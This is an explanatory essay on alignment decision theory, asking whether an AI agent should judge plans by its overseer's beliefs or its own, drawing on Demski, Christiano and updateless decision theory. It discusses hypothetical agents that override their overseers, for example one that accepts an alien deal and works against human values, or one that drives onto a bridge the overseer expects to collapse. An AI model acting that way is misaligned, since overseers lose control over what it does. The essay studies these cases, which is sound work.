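# Combining an overseer's values with an AI's better-informed beliefs when judging policies

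## The overseer's values, two sets of beliefs, and three ways to combine them

When an AI system (the agent) acts on people's behalf, they need a way to judge its plans in advance. The overseer is the person or group whose values the agent should serve and who scores those plans. Scoring a plan requires values, which determine how good each possible outcome would be, and beliefs, which determine how likely each outcome is. The values are the overseer's, but the beliefs could be either the overseer's or the agent's, and the agent may have read, measured and calculated more than the overseer ever will. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have defended both options, as well as a compromise that uses the agent's beliefs only where the overseer has reason to trust them.

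For example, an agent might have to get the overseer's truck across a river by an old bridge or a ferry. The overseer assigns a value of 10 to a quick crossing by bridge, −20 to losing the truck if the bridge collapses, and 4 to the slow but certain ferry crossing. The overseer thinks the bridge has a 0.9 chance of holding, while the agent puts the chance at 0.2.

### Values, beliefs and expected utility

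The numbers 10, −20 and 4 make up the overseer's utility function, $U_H$, which measures how good each outcome is by the overseer's values. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, so doubling them all or adding 100 to each would change no choice. A collapse is 24 worse than the ferry and a safe crossing is 6 better, so compared with the ferry, the overseer considers a collapse four times as bad as a safe crossing is good. The overseer's probabilities, $P_H$, and the agent's, $P_A$, are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

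Decision theorists judge an act whose result is uncertain by its expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines this as the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These must be the probabilities of the outcomes given that act. The entry gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he will pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing.

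The bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 under the overseer's beliefs and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14 under the agent's. The ferry is worth 4 under both. So the bridge is the better choice under the overseer's beliefs and the ferry is better under the agent's, although both calculations use the same values.

A difference in belief does not always have this effect. The bridge beats the ferry whenever its chance of holding is above 0.8, so an agent that put the chance at 0.85 would value the bridge at 5.5 and agree with the overseer about what to do. The choice depends on whose probability is used only when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.8. The values 7 and −14 are expected utilities, which reflect someone's beliefs about the bridge before they know whether the truck will get across the river or fall in.

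A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and updating means revising them in light of that evidence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard Bayesian picture, in which a reasoner starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out the ones that conflict with what it observes. Inconclusive evidence changes the probabilities of the possible environments without ruling any out.

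Suppose the agent, like the overseer, began by giving the bridge a 0.9 chance of holding, and then received a warning from a strain sensor that goes off at 90% of bridges about to collapse and 2.5% of sound ones. Among 4,000 such bridges, 3,600 would hold and 400 would collapse. The sensor would go off at 90 of the sound bridges and 360 of those about to collapse, so a bridge with a warning holds in 90 cases out of 450, which gives the agent's 0.2. But the agent could also have arrived at 0.2 without a warning, by starting from a prior that gives old bridges a lower chance of holding.

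### Choosing a whole policy

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet. With the sensor in place there are two situations, a warning and no warning, and two things to do in each, which makes four policies. Someone who holds the 0.9 prior and knows the sensor's error rates can score all of them before the sensor has given any reading:

| Policy | Expected utility by the 0.9 prior |
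|---|---|
| Ferry after a warning, bridge otherwise | 9.0 |
| Bridge in either case | 7.0 |
| Ferry in either case | 4.0 |
| Bridge after a warning, ferry otherwise | 2.0 |

The best policy sends the truck by ferry after a warning. An agent that waited for the warning, updated to 0.2 and then picked the better act would also send it by ferry.

Updateless choice means choosing a whole policy by a fixed prior, as in the table, instead of choosing each act by updated beliefs. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the two methods yield the same policies in normal problems but can yield different ones in some problems where another party responds to what the agent would do. The standard case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads,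 it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would now only lose it 100 dollars. Wei Dai (2009) proposed an algorithm that pays in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

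Newcomb's problem is the older puzzle behind this one. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the chooser would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average 990,000 dollars, while those who take both average 11,000. Evidential decision theorists weight outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, so they take one box. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes, and they take both because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. Philosophers still disagree, and the same dispute arises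 for any formula that contains "the probability of an outcome given a policy".

### The three rules

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the updateless method as a search over complete mappings from inputs to outputs: score each mapping by the probability-weighted sum of utilities that would follow from implementing it, keep the best, and then act on it whatever input arrives. The same form serves for judging an agent. Let $\pi$ stand for a policy and $s$ for a complete way the world might go. The overseer-belief rule picks

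$$\pi_{\text{overseer}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{s} P_H(s \mid \pi)\, U_H(s),$$

and the agent-belief rule picks

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{s} P_A(s \mid \pi)\, U_H(s).$$

Under each rule, a policy's total is the sum, over every way the world might go, of the utility of that outcome multiplied by its probability given the policy. The best policy is the one with the largest total. Both formulas use $U_H$ and differ only in the subscript on $P$.

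The unknown in both formulas is a policy rather than a single act because acts that look fine individually can fail to fit together. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent and asks it to choose between 10 and 20 dollars. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that makes each choice separately can settle on 10 dollars if its prior leads it to expect the simulated agent to choose 10. An agent that makes both choices together always chooses 20 dollars.

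If the truck's only policies are "take the bridge" and "take the ferry", the overseer-belief rule picks the bridge and the agent-belief rule picks the ferry. But an overseer who knows about the sensor and its error rates can also score the policy of heeding the sensor. That policy scores highest under the overseer's own 0.9 prior, so both rules pick the ferry after a warning. The rules still conflict if the overseer doesn't know the sensor exists, or if the agent's 0.2 came from a lower prior rather than a warning.

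The trusted-belief rule uses $P_A$ only on questions where the overseer, judging by $P_H$, expects it to do better than $P_H$, and uses $P_H$ for everything else. An overseer who thinks the agent is good at judging bridges would adopt its 0.2 and send the truck by ferry, while one who suspects the agent of misreading engineering data would keep 0.9 and send the truck over the bridge. An overseer might also accept the agent's figures on load and corrosion but rely on their own probability that the ferry crew is on strike. An overseer who prefers the agent's probabilities for every decision has what philosophers call total trust.

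Each of the three rules sets a standard for judging policies but does not specify how an agent could meet it. The agent cannot look up $U_H$ or $P_H$, so it has to estimate them using its own beliefs, even under the overseer-belief rule.

### Where the question came from

An early version of the overseer-belief idea appeared in a 2009 comment under Dai's post. The commenter proposed that an AI should do what its creator would want it to do. In the commenter's thought experiment, the creator has enough time and computing power to fill in a giant table with the best output for every input the AI might receive, and the AI looks up its output in the table. The table is a policy, and the creator fills it in using the expectations they have when writing the code. That is why, as the commenter pointed out, this AI would pay in counterfactual mugging.

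Paul Christiano introduced the word "overseer" to this discussion in a 2014 proposal, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. An agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with goal-directed design, which Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes as first formulating a utility function and then building an agent that tries to maximize it. He acknowledged that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the lesser of their two abilities limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they are not.

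Part of Christiano's answer was to improve the judge. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so we can imagine him giving it with powerful computers, many assistants, plenty of time and even hindsight. The beliefs behind the rating may then be far better than the actual Hugh's.

Christiano's essay also has a bridge example, but in it the overseer, Hugh, has the better information. Arthur, the AI, thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is the action most likely to be best. The ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to penalize a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only a little, or to give the top rating to the action that was best given what was known at the time. In the truck example, too,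 a ranking of the three outcomes would not be enough to decide when to take the ferry.

The agent-belief rule, by contrast, comes from value learning. *Embedded Agency* describes value learning as a task in which a successor agent must learn the goals of the agent that built it, even though that agent is inconsistent and less intelligent. Once the successor has learned $U_H$, the natural next step is to pursue it using its own probabilities, since those are the best it has.

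In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski (2018) compared the two rules and gave a formula for each. He had claimed, in a conversation with Stuart Armstrong, that an agent could learn a person's utility function, try to maximize it and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. Armstrong, who was then working on how hard it is to infer human values, asked for specific examples, and the post gives them. The formulas choose one act for each state of the agent's knowledge, and Demski set aside the difference between that and choosing a whole policy. He also let the overseer read "given that the agent does this" either evidentially or causally, so what the agent does in Newcomb's problem would depend on how the overseer reasons. Demski first called the proposal "policy approval", but he worried that readers would confuse it with Christiano's approval-directed agents and changed the name to "policy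 alignment" when Dai suggested it.

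## The case for judging by the overseer's own beliefs

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski reasoned that, leaving human irrationality aside, people want a helper to do what they prefer. Those preferences depend on beliefs as much as on values. In the truck example, an agent that keeps the overseer's utilities but uses its own probability of 0.2 will do something the overseer doesn't want, at least until someone shows the overseer why 0.2 is a better estimate than 0.9.

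For each state of knowledge $e$ the agent might be in, Demski's formula picks the act $a$ that scores highest:

$$a^*(e) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_H(s \mid \text{the agent does } a \text{ when it knows } e)\; U_H(s)$$

The overseer scores each act without assuming that the agent has learned $e$, so this method is a form of updateless choice that uses the overseer's prior instead of the agent's. Updateless choice keeps an AI from making later decisions that its earlier self would predictably have disliked, and Demski wanted the same protection for the overseer. The formula also gives the same result no matter how one divides the overseer's preferences into beliefs and values, so the agent doesn't have to learn the two separately.

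Demski tested the agent-belief rule by imagining a favorable case in which an agent knows $U_H$ exactly from the start and chooses its actions updatelessly, using its own prior. If this agent still does things the overseer would reject, its beliefs must be the cause.

### A digit of pi that only the agent knows

Suppose that Omega, the predictor in counterfactual mugging, uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent starts with a database of theorems that includes the first million digits of pi, and Demski counts this database as part of the agent's prior. The overseer knows at most the first hundred digits. Omega picks a digit that the agent knows and the overseer doesn't. If the digit is odd, it counts as heads and Omega asks for payment. If it is even, it counts as tails. Demski's example has no amounts, so the figures below use the $100 and $10,000 from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*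 (2009).

Say the digit is odd. The overseer, who has no idea, gives that a probability of 0.5, while the agent gives it 1.

| Policy | Expected value by the overseer's prior | Expected value by the agent's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 4,950 dollars | −100 dollars |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 |

The overseer wants the agent to pay, but the agent refuses. Its updateless method doesn't help, because its prior already included the digit and there is no later update to ignore. The agent would pay only if its prior probability for "odd" were below about 0.99. If Omega approaches the overseer instead, the agent may try to stop the overseer from paying, as far as the rest of $U_H$ allows.

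One commenter thought the agent should do exactly this, since it knows the overseer will lose money. Demski replied that the argument for paying needs both Omega and the chooser to be uncertain about the digit, so the answer depends on whose prior is used. He conceded that the example won't persuade anyone who would refuse to pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging. The commenter still found it strange that an overseer would refuse to pay if they knew the digit, yet would want the agent to pay if they knew only that the agent knew it. But the original puzzle is strange in the same way, since the person is asked to pay only after losing.

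Whether the overseer wants the agent to pay also depends on $P_H$, in particular on the overseer's beliefs about predictors. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a rival to Omega who gives 10,000 dollars to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Someone who expects to meet one of the two, and thinks the chance of its being the rival is above about 0.33, does better with a policy of refusing.

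For readers unmoved by counterfactual mugging, Demski offered another problem. Omega puts 1,000 dollars in a box if it predicts that the agent will take half of the money inside, and 10 dollars if it predicts that the agent will take all of it. Omega's algorithm is simple, and the agent's database happens to contain a short proof of what Omega does. An agent following the agent-belief rule knows how much is in the box, so it takes everything, because half would be less, and gets 10 dollars. An overseer without the proof could reason that an agent that takes half will probably get 500 dollars, and that taking half is better on average if Omega's predictions are right more than about 67% of the time.

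A commenter objected that a proof of what Omega does would also settle what the agent does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the agent might not recognize this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The agent would then treat the prediction as a fact that didn't depend on its choice. The commenter also pointed out that an agent with a good decision theory could get the $500 using its own beliefs if its prior didn't include the proof. Demski agreed, as long as the prior kept enough other knowledge for the agent to understand the problem.

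### A prior with too little in it

The natural repair, then, is to keep facts that the overseer lacks out of the agent's prior. Demski's second case takes this to the extreme with the Solomonoff prior, which contains no information about our world in particular. It gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs, so our world may not rank very high.

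Suppose a simpler world is inhabited by Omegas with alien values. They offer to pursue human values in their world if the agent pursues the Omegas' values in most worlds, including ours. If the prior makes their world a thousand times as probable as ours, a gain there outweighs any loss here that is less than a thousand times as large. An agent that chooses its whole policy by this prior would accept the deal and work against human values on Earth. Observing that it is on Earth would make no difference, because an updateless agent still counts the other worlds when it chooses.

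Demski didn't find this particular story likely, but he thought it plausible that some strange worlds would have a higher Solomonoff probability than ours. An agent that judges by $P_H$ turns the deal down unless humans themselves would approve of it.

As the two cases show, the designer of an agent-belief system has to put the right amount of information in the agent's prior. An agent with too much turns down deals the overseer would want, and one with too little behaves absurdly because it can't tell what its policies would lead to. Demski described the main point of his post as the intuition that the right prior to hold fixed is the human one. Fixing the human prior might also let researchers avoid the open problem in decision theory of how to reason updatelessly about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out yet, though he listed that advantage as very speculative.

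### An urgent plan on which the priors clash

In the remaining case, the agent and the overseer simply start from different priors, and neither is better informed. The agent expects a plan to have many good consequences, the overseer expects many bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right.

In the truck example, suppose the river is rising and the agent has to choose at once. This time the agent gives the bridge a 0.95 chance of holding, while the overseer gives it 0.3. Taking the bridge has an expected value of 8.5 under the agent's beliefs and −11 under the overseer's, compared with 4 for the ferry. An agent that follows the agent-belief rule therefore drives onto a bridge that the overseer expects to collapse, while one that follows the overseer-belief rule takes the ferry.

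Demski admitted that an agent pursuing human values by its own beliefs might have set up safeguards before things reached this point, because people want to be involved in big decisions about their future. He still thought that, once in this situation, the agent that defers to human beliefs does the right thing.

That is too strong as a claim about results, since the example doesn't specify whether the bridge will hold. If it will, taking the ferry leaves the overseer 6 worse off. But when the overseer is deciding which kind of agent to build, they have only their own estimate. By that estimate, the agent-belief rule leaves them 15 worse off in this situation, and no one has given them a reason to revise it.

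Since the agent still has to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$ using its own beliefs, Demski considered whether the same clash could return through those estimates. He judged the danger smaller. The overseer-belief rule fails in the bridge example only if the agent misjudges the overseer. To stay off the bridge, the agent only has to know that the overseer would object to crossing, and it can be quite sure of that even if it thinks the overseer is wrong about the bridge.

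### Whether the rule caps the agent at human knowledge

The commenters objected mostly because they thought that human beliefs are poor and that an agent tied to them could do no better than humans. One wrote that the whole point of a smarter agent is that it can achieve outcomes "I can't foresee in ways I can't think up."

Another commenter gave the example of an agent that knows the winning lottery numbers, perhaps from a very complex simulation, but has no chance to explain. Surely it should buy the ticket, even though the overseer would disapprove. The same commenter compared Demski's proposal to choosing imitation learning over inverse reinforcement learning. An imitation learner learns to copy what a person does, while an inverse reinforcement learner infers the person's goals from their behavior and then pursues them. The two methods differ when the person and the system know different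 things, and a pure imitator can't exceed the person's intelligence.

Demski answered the lottery example by judging the agent's policy instead of the single act. If the overseer thinks the agent is well calibrated about lottery tickets (its confidence matches how often it is right), they will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the agent is sure of the numbers, even if they don't know that the agent is sure now. If they think the agent is badly calibrated, they have no reason to want the ticket.

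The overseer can need very little confidence in the agent to favor acting on its beliefs. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 dollars and has one chance in 100 million of winning 10 million dollars. A random ticket loses 1.90 dollars on average. By the overseer's beliefs, buying only when the agent is sure a ticket will win makes money on average if the agent has more than one chance in five million of being right on those occasions. If that chance is one in a thousand, the policy gains an average of 9,998 dollars per ticket. So the two rules disagree about the ticket only if the overseer is almost certain that the agent's confidence is no evidence that the ticket will win. The threshold is this low because the prize is unusually large relative to the price. To drive onto the bridge on the agent's word, the overseer would need to think the bridge at least 80% likely to hold.

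The commenter wasn't fully satisfied, and the remaining disagreement was mainly about what "aligned" should mean. If an agent had the true utility function and a prior that exactly matched the actual world, the commenter would have called the problem solved, even if the agent could never justify its prior to anyone. Demski replied that people would have no reason to trust such an agent and might sensibly shut it down for being overconfident. He wanted a good argument for trusting the agent, and he thought this required taking human beliefs into account. The commenter agreed with that aim for practical reasons, because no one knows how to build the perfect agent.

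Demski's other replies concern what the agent can do while keeping to $P_H$. For one, it can search through more plans. A driver with twelve deliveries can make them in 479,001,600 different orders. Even a driver who knows every travel time can't compare all the routes, but an agent with the same beliefs and more computing power can find the fastest. Demski's own example was a person who can state management problems at work as formal planning problems and wants the answers. The agent runs its planning program and reports the result if the person trusts the program, but doesn't run it if they suspect it would solve the problem as stated and cause trouble elsewhere. Demski acknowledged that this approach has a weakness, since people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

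A commenter found a technical difficulty. The overseer would like the agent to "tell me the right answer," but the agent actually outputs one particular answer. Before the search, the driver would give any particular route about one chance in 479 million of being the fastest, so recommending it looks pointless when judged by $P_H$. If "tell me the right answer" counts as a basic act, it is unclear why "do the right thing" shouldn't count too, and that would bring back all the dangers of an agent acting on its own judgment. Demski said he would try to prove that his agent could do what he thought it could.

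The formula suggests a partial answer. The agent's state of knowledge includes the route the planning program returned, so the overseer can score the rule "recommend this route when the program returns it," which applies only in worlds where the program returns that route. The rule scores well if the overseer trusts the program. That trust doesn't support "do the right thing" in the same way, because "do the right thing" doesn't name a method for the overseer to assess.

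The same reasoning lets the agent use other people's beliefs, or a machine's. If the overseer trusts some algorithm more than themselves, the agent can maximize expected $U_H$ by the algorithm's probabilities, since the overseer would prefer that. The overseer can also make this trust conditional on something the agent can check. How far such trust should go is a separate question, but the overseer can trust the algorithm without following its reasoning. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagined a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed someone is, even without understanding the theory.

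### Which kinds of knowledge the rule limits

These replies place no limit on the facts an agent can use. A policy can respond to a sensor the overseer has never looked at, or to the trillionth line of a data file, as long as the overseer has some view of what such data would mean. The cap comes from that view, which consists of the hypotheses to which $P_H$ assigns non-negligible probability and the methods that count as reliable under it.

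Suppose the agent suspects that steady wind can shake the old bridge apart, and the overseer gives this a one-in-a-million chance. If the agent then records vibrations that are ten million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, updating $P_H$ on the recording makes the hypothesis about 91% probable. The agent can then act on the discovery even though the overseer was initially dismissive. But if $P_H$ gave the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no recording would ever raise it. The same data would also leave the overseer's estimate unchanged if they considered vibration sensors useless.

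Demski made a similar point when he called the claim that human beliefs are too poor to use "somewhat true and somewhat not". An agent choosing by a fixed prior usually acts as if it had updated, so much of the objection no longer applies if people can eventually learn almost anything.

This reply leaves two difficulties. The evidence may include large streams of data that no human can understand, so the overseer can't have a considered opinion on what the agent should do for each possible stream. Demski suggested that the agent could instead choose among compact descriptions of policies, such as computer programs. But a short program can also be beyond human understanding, and he wasn't entirely satisfied with this answer.

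Dai doubted that anything in his own $P_H$ was worth preserving, and said he might happily change it in any number of ways if given the correct solutions to certain philosophical problems. He thought the choice between $P_H$ and $P_A$ depended mostly on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a more intelligent agent should work out the correct probabilities and use them. If they express how much a person cares about each world, the agent should perhaps learn that person's probabilities. Demski replied that someone this unsure would change their beliefs a great deal after hearing good philosophical arguments. A policy chosen by their prior would account for this, and might use a lot of computing power to find such arguments. But Demski also said that he did not entirely believe in updateless choice, and that he believed in policy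 alignment only to the same extent.

### How an agent with the overseer's prior can outperform the overseer

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees that the agent should take on the overseer's prior as well as their utility function, because running the agent should be a rational decision from the overseer's point of view. But she notes that inferring someone's prior and utility function from their behavior requires assuming that they act nearly optimally given both. If the overseer already does, it is puzzling how an agent with the same prior and goals could do any better.

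Her answer is that the agent can take actions and observe things that the overseer can't. For example, a drone might be more useful than a person for inspecting the underside of a bridge, even if the two had the same beliefs.

Kosoy accounts for the greater intelligence people hope for from AI, and not just better equipment, by counting a computer as equipment. In Turing reinforcement learning, the framework she uses for this, the agent has access to a programmable computer. Writing a program is an action and reading its output is an observation, so the agent learns the result of a long calculation by observing it, as it would a sensor reading. The overseer and the agent can share a prior about what a program will print, but only the agent can run it a billion times before deciding. Kosoy adds that access to the computer effectively gives the agent a richer set of hypotheses than the overseer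 has, since the agent can consider worlds too complicated to work through by hand.

This strengthens Demski's reply about searching through more plans, because it explains how extra computation can help without changing the prior. It doesn't remove the cap on methods, since the agent benefits from a program's output only if that output is informative about the world under the shared prior. Kosoy also left open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when several hypotheses predict the same observations.

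### Physicists who marked right answers wrong

Graders of a physics test ran into the cap in October 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a final answer supplied by an expert. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. The best of the five agents tested was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run code.

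Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists who ran the test, described the grading in a post quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026). Astra's initial score was in the high 80s, in percent. When the team looked into its apparent mistakes, Astra insisted that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

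An overseer who fully believed the original answers would have wanted Astra to give the wrong answer to about five problems. But physicists know that long calculations often contain slips, so by their own beliefs, it is a good policy for an AI to point out disagreements and defend its calculation. They found the errors by checking such disagreements. The experts accepted Astra's answers only after finding the mistakes in their own work, contrary to Tabarrok's conclusion that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. Demski's rule would have them learn from an agent in this way.

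Taking an agent's word would have worked less well. Without web search, Astra wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. The weakest agent with web search, GLM 5.3, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, so an overseer who preferred its answers to the experts' would usually have been worse off. The problems were also well suited to checking, since they applied known techniques and had definite answers. When no human can redo a calculation, the overseer has to rely on the agent's record on checkable problems like these.

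Errors by graders are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks. For three of these, which draw on public exercises and exams, they looked at 152 questions on which the original grading had rejected every attempt. They attributed four of these cases to errors by the model and the other 148 to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, the same quantity. Correcting that took a line of algebra and no new beliefs about the rope. Sol also had real failures. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, its average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% once the reviewers removed flawed questions, which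 still left more than a fifth of its answers wrong.

### Students that surpass their teachers

Researchers have also tested whether a system trained only on a weaker judge's answers can surpass the judge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-4-level model only on the predictions of a far weaker GPT-2-level model. The stronger model outperformed its teacher and closed a substantial part of the gap between the two levels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) connects this to the plan to have humans supervise models more capable than themselves.

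Theorists have since looked for the reasons, mostly in simple models they can analyze exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student does better if training stops early, after it has learned the broad pattern in the teacher's answers but before it has copied too many of the mistakes. Training on a small number of examples can have a similar effect, because the student can't learn to reproduce the teacher exactly from so few. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization also depends on the student's earlier training. They prove that, under their assumptions, the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's consistent errors (its bias).

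The kind of error also matters in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which compares how quickly the teacher's and student's errors shrink as the amount of data grows. If the teacher is already optimally tuned, the student can't improve faster. Otherwise, a well-tuned student can always improve faster when the teacher's errors come mainly from random variation, but only in some cases when they come mainly from bias. In some of those cases, the student learns at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error never shrinks to zero.

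So the imitation-learning objection is too strong as a general claim, because a student can learn from a person's answers without inheriting all their mistakes. But the researchers in these studies measure success against the true answers. An overseer who scored the student by $P_H$ would count some of its improvements as errors, as the physicists did at first with Astra. Demski's proposal would allow the agent to correct random slips. He expected human beliefs to be incoherent, so the agent would have to work out which parts of $P_H$ to treat as irrational, as value learning already must for $U_H$. A consistent bias is harder to correct, because it looks to the overseer like any other belief.

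## The case for pairing the overseer's values with the agent's beliefs

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man starting across a bridge that others have found to be unsafe. Mill wrote that if there is no time to warn him, anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river." The rescuer overrides the man's belief about the bridge but acts on the man's own values.

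The agent-belief rule extends this reasoning to everything an agent does. People mostly want help for its results, and a helper with more accurate beliefs gets them results they value more. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 old bridges a 0.2 chance of holding, and 20 of them do hold. An overseer who puts the chance at 0.9 would send a truck over every one, for a total of 20 × 10 + 80 × (−20) = −1,400. Taking the ferry each time would yield 400, so acting on the overseer's beliefs leaves the overseer 1,800 worse off by their own values.

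More generally, if the agent's probabilities match how often things actually happen in every kind of case it can tell apart, then, leaving aside problems with predictors like Omega, no other way of using the same information gives a higher average $U_H$. This is the best argument for the rule, and it depends entirely on the agent's probabilities being accurate.

However, Mill thought that if the bridge is only dangerous, and not certain to collapse, one should warn the man but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. His reason was that only the man can judge whether his motive for crossing justifies the risk. If the bridge is sure to collapse, all the rescuer has to know about the man's values is that he doesn't want to fall in, but if it has a 0.2 chance of holding, the rescuer also has to know how badly he wants to get across. In the truck example, the bridge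 would be the better choice even at 0.2 if a quick crossing were worth more than 100 instead of 10. An agent that knew $U_H$ exactly could make this judgment, but one that is still learning $U_H$ is in the same position as Mill's rescuer.

### Choosing as an informed guardian would

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argued that what people would want if they knew the facts can matter more than what they want now. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. She has two medicines and must give both children the same one. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment. The second leaves one child with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

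| Medicine | Outcome in the first state | Outcome in the second state | Expected utility for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

A guardian who cared about only one of the children, and knew only the odds, would choose the risky medicine. So would anyone who follows the ex ante Pareto principle, which favors an option that has higher expected utility for everyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the equal medicine. They assume she rightly gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off, so she would choose it if she knew which child would be lucky, whether Adam or Bill. By their Principle of Full Information, someone who knows that they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way now.

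Their argument also includes a case closer to that of an overseer and an agent. In it, Teresa knows the risky medicine will cure Adam and leave Bill severely impaired, but Bill's guardian thinks the odds are even and approves. Teresa can't justify the medicine to Bill by citing that approval, because she knows it comes from ignorance. Similarly, an agent that knows a bridge is about to collapse can't justify crossing it by citing the approval of an overseer who doesn't know.

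The principle doesn't settle the truck example. A fully informed overseer would take the bridge if it was going to hold and the ferry if it wasn't, so neither choice is best in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge the same limit when only Adam's interests are at stake. They also allow that if Adam and Bill had engaged Teresa to serve their expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what they both prefer. An AI agent acting for an overseer is more like such a representative than like a stranger with medicine to give away. The point about the guardian's ignorance does carry over to the AI case, and it is much stronger when the agent knows a fact than when it merely assigns a different probability.

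### Before and after the uncertainty is resolved

Welfare economists have long faced a similar choice when judging policies for a society. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish people's preferences before an uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) from their preferences afterward (ex post). The ex ante criterion respects any ranking of uncertain prospects that everyone shares, even if people reached it from different beliefs. The ex post criterion uses only each person's evaluation of the outcome in each possible state, and society then weighs the states by its own decision principle. The overseer-belief rule resembles the ex ante criterion, and the agent-belief rule resembles the ex post one.

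According to Mongin and Pivato, one can accept both criteria under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people have to form their own. Teresa faces a conflict even with given probabilities because she gives extra weight to the worse-off child instead of just adding up utilities. *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (Hammond 1981) was among the first papers to examine the conflict. Early writers thought the only ways to resolve it were to adopt one criterion or the other.

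The ex ante criterion can give very bad results when people agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose two partners own the truck. The first has the overseer's original values and gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of holding. The second wants the insurance money and so values a collapse at 10, a safe crossing at −20 and the ferry at 4. This partner gives the bridge only a 0.1 chance of holding. Each partner values the bridge at 7 and prefers it to the ferry. But for any single probability applied to both partners, their values for the bridge add up to −10, while their values for the ferry add up to 8.

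Mongin (2017) calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that agreement without shared reasons has no normative standing. When the overseer is a group, its approval of a plan could be spurious in this way, and judging the plan by a single set of probabilities would reveal this. But the example doesn't favor the agent's probabilities in particular, because using either partner's probability for both would also show that the ferry is better overall.

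### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government in which voters would supply the values and speculators the beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal would become law whenever a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare.

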